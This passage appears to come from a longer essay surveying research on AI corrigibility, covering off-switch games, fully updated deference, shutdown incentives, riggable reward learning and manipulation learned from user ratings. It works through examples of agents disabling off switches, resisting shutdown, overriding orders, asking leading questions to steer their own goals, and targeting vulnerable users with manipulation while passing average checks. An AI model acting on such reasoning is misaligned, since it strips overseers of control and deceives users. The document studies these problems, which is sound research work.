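Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is therefore better whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent (e < 1 − p).

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if the human errs 3% of the time | Value of deferring if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 40% |
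| 80% | 6.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 1% |

An agent that is 60% confident should defer even to someone who is wrong more than a third of the time. At 95% confidence, it should overrule anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time.

The limit is higher when a mistake would do serious harm. On the shared drive, deleting wanted files is worth −50, and the agent can archive them if the manager refuses. If no clarification will come later, the agent should defer at 95% confidence unless she is wrong more than 42% of the time. But the limit still falls as the agent becomes more confident, to about 12% at 99% confidence and 1.4% at 99.9%.

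Real people make more mistakes when a decision is close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the probability that the human allows the action, π(U), rise smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, and a strong expectation that the action is good or bad weakens it. Sometimes the robot shouldn't wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear goal, and the toddler is a poor judge of when it should stop.

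Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot with too much uncertainty keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to help. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

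### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The agent is 60% sure that it is good, and the human who can switch the agent off errs 10% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 5. If the agent could watch her for a month, it would get evidence that is wrong only 5% of the time. Disabling the switch, watching her and then deciding is worth 10 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 5.5, if the delay doesn't reduce the action's value. After favourable evidence, the agent would be 97% sure that the action is good and would no longer defer to someone who errs 10% of the time.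 An agent that can foresee this has a reason to disable the switch now, while still quite uncertain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the problem of fully updated deference as an objection to the research programme that Russell leads at Berkeley. The objection is that an agent may defer while it is learning, but once it has learned all it can, it will pursue its best estimate of the goal like any agent with a fixed objective.

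The objection is most serious when the agent learns the wrong thing, since an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people about that. But it has no doubt that it should make paperclips, so nothing people do would persuade it to stop. The agent that considered only the size and age of the manager's files, when she cared about confidentiality, was in a similar position.

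The agent has a reason to defer to people only if it believes that their decisions reflect what they want. But an agent that believes this can learn from those decisions, so its uncertainty will shrink. Designers would therefore struggle to keep the agent permanently unsure without removing its reason to defer.

### Obedience when the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so these robots value the risky action at 2 or 54. They take it whatever the human orders, and continue even if she then tells them to shut down.

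The error and the bad value of θ occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can't make up for this in the other cases, so she expects a loss whatever she does. The robot doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong, so it has no reason to treat her order as a correction. Carey notes that a mistake in the robot's starting beliefs could have the same effect.

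Following every order can also lead to worse results. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If its model is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better if the person makes mistakes. It gains this advantage only by disobeying some orders. As it learns, it disobeys more of them, until it follows only the orders that are right.

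The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the blindly obedient one. On the shared drive, an agent that tracks only size and age would see an order to delete small, recent files as a mistake, while an agent that tracks many other features could more easily find a reason for the order.

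Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it been the first. The robot's estimation method should make it follow almost any first order, so if it often finds that it would not have, this suggests that its model is missing features. In that case, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

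Carey replies that the test assumes the rest of the robot works properly. Suppose the agent on the shared drive can't tell archiving from deleting and records both as "clearing" a file. As long as the manager asks it to archive files, it predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. It could then start deleting files on its own initiative.

Milli and colleagues argue for autonomy, but they conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now because any model of human preferences almost certainly contains mistakes.

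### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

An agent may also have a reason to bypass a human who never makes mistakes, if it has information that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that will delete her files. The code is either legacy, which works on version 1.0, or modern, which works on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code.

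| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This policy has an expected value of 1. Running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code raises the expected value to 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the agent run some code without asking the user, even though both want the same thing and she never decides badly.

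If the agent instead told her which kind of code it has, she could make every decision herself, for an expected result of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell her everything it has observed.

Partial measures are less reliable. In some of the games, the agent defers less under the best plan when the human is given more information, the agent is given less, or the two are allowed to exchange limited messages. An agent on a long task may have read thousands of files, so it will rarely be able to report everything.

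*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. These include the agent knowing what the human has observed and the human never asking it to shut down unnecessarily, but few working relationships meet either condition perfectly.

### Listening without obeying

In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, but her answer may be misleading because she might misspeak or say what she thinks she ought to want. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better on average by booking without asking. At 2%, Rob should book the hotel whatever she says.

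Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem here, so it never expects to lose by listening. But it can listen to Alice and then ignore her. Neth concludes that proving an agent values information would not guarantee that it defers.

Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to ignore an unreliable refusal if Rob's starting belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and a good starting belief about those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

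Some agents might refuse the information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that works with ranges of probabilities, may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Designers have good reasons to build such agents, because caution about worst cases protects against other mistakes. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly. Neth shows that these agents can refuse information, but not that they often would.

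### Making deference a separate aim

Designers could instead require the agent to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes about the goal. If programmers hard-code this response in Carey's robot, the average result is 0.9 instead of a loss, because the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one.

The faulty robot still wants to continue, though, and it knows about the hard-coded response, so it will avoid situations in which she could give the order if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem, because even a robot with the correct formula then shuts itself down.

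A compromise called utility indifference gives the agent exactly the utility it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch takes the robot a little effort, but fails if the robot gains even slightly from doing so, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts. *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggests that the difficulty is general, proving that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this requires a sacrifice.

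*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking the agent's aims instead of adding them together. The proposal starts from a proof that no agent maximising a single reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on. It can instead tamper with its reward so that every later step yields more than twice the normal maximum, which gives a simple maximiser an obvious reason to tamper.

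Under the proposal, separate rewards cover shutdown, tampering and catastrophic actions. The agent considers its task reward only after satisfying these other rewards, so no amount of task reward can justify disabling its shutdown switch. If the manager told such an agent to stop deleting files, it would stop even if it were 99.9% sure that she was mistaken.

Obeying in such cases does worse than acting if the agent's confidence is justified. In the earlier table, an agent with 99% confidence loses 0.9 by deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time. But if agents that report 99% confidence are right only 85% of the time, deferring is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 7. A firm rule to defer protects against this overconfidence, which a rule based on the agent's own uncertainty can't do.

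Designers who rank the aims would still have to define them and anticipate loopholes. For example, an agent that leaves the manager's messages unread until it has finished deleting the files has neither disabled a switch nor refused an order. A strict ranking could also paralyse the agent if almost every useful action carried some tiny risk of interfering with shutdown. Carey suggests a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, with some incentive for the agent to keep the module working. People could then switch the agent off even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes.

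### How an agent could steer what it learns

An agent that obeys every instruction can still influence which instructions it receives. The delayed specification game rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect what the human announces or when.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive is 60% sure that the project files are unwanted and can ask the manager one question. If it asks neutrally, she answers correctly. If it asks whether it should "clear out the obsolete clutter", she says yes whether or not she wants the files. The agent's designers have told it to treat whatever she says as the goal, so it values a yes at 10, because it can delete the files, and a no at 6, because it has to archive them. The neutral question has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 and the leading question has a value of 10, so the agent asks the leading question and deletes the files.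 The actual value to her of deleting them is −14 on average.

An agent that treats her answer as evidence about a fixed goal would ask the neutral question instead. It knows that she would agree to the leading question in any case, so it would learn nothing from her yes and would archive the files, for a value of 6. The neutral question is still worth 8.4. If the agent didn't know that wording affects her answers, it might ask the leading question by accident, but it would have no reason to choose it deliberately.

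Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that separate these cases. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible state of affairs in the world. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they can't change which R is right for each μ. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning the agent can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn.

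The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the process is riggable. The child picks a goal by picking a parent.
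- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The average goal is the same whichever parent the child asks, but the actual goal may differ.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its side loses instead. With or without the swap, each colour has an equal chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

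A riggable process can make the agent act against every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the child's goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, because the reward for becoming a banker would be 10 minus 1, which is more than the reward of 1 for becoming a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues tested simple learning agents in a small gridworld with money to collect for the banker's goal, a stethoscope for the doctor's, and a parent on either side. For comparison, they gave other agents a fixed definition of the right goal, which was whatever the mother would say if asked. The table shows how much reward each agent earned under that goal.

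| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Ordinary agent | Agent with the fixed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visited the mother before taking the money, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Asked the father because he was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
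| Both give the same answer, which the agent doesn't know | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for an agent that expects clarification. The agent could predict that either parent would say doctor, but its goal still gave half the weight to banker until someone told it the answer. It calculated that refusing to ask was worth 4.9.

The fixed definition is an example of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to follow the goal someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write in the real envelope, but this doesn't change what the person would have written if the agent had stayed off.

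This remedy works better when later instructions reveal a goal the manager already had than when they revise it. If she changes her mind after seeing a list of the files, an agent that follows what she would have said without its help must ignore the change. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, which progressive goal specification is meant to avoid.

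### Whose preferences count when the agent can change them

If a person's goals can really change, an agent might change them, not just misread them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her new one.

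The problem is harder if the assistant caused the change. An assistant that maximises Alice's future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the human's reward parameter θ change over time. The next state and the next θ both depend on the current state, the current θ and the agent's action:

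T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently never wants to see them, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them, even if he stopped believing.

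Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, as recommender systems do when they maximise clicks. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, but each later one scores 100, so converting him raises the total score if there are more than two steps. A system that always used his initial preferences would not convert him, but if he believed the theories from the start, it would keep him believing them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that always followed a user's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise have come to question.

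On the shared drive, an agent that maximised the manager's satisfaction at the end of the job might persuade her that the old project doesn't matter. An agent that kept to her first instruction would not try this, but it would ignore a revision she made for good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the agent should maximise, and none solved the problem. Some rewarded influence that people wouldn't want. Others were so cautious that in many situations the best policy was to do nothing. They also argue that the mathematics can't always separate good influence from bad. If Bob had instead learned something he was glad to know, most people would judge the influence differently, even though the numbers could be the same. Showing the manager two mock-ups of a reorganised drive is also meant to change what she asks for, and she would probably welcome it.

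They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. An agent might likewise aim for acceptable compromises instead of a single correct answer. Its designers would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Training a language model on users' ratings can teach it to manipulate those users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

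The researchers tried to reduce the manipulation with further safety training and by using another model to filter out bad examples. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the results show that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but they don't measure how often deployed models manipulate people.

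A milder effect has appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery could affect an agent's instructions in a similar way to planned manipulation, though the two aren't the same. If the agent on the shared drive praises the manager's first idea for reorganising the files, she may never make the correction she otherwise would have.
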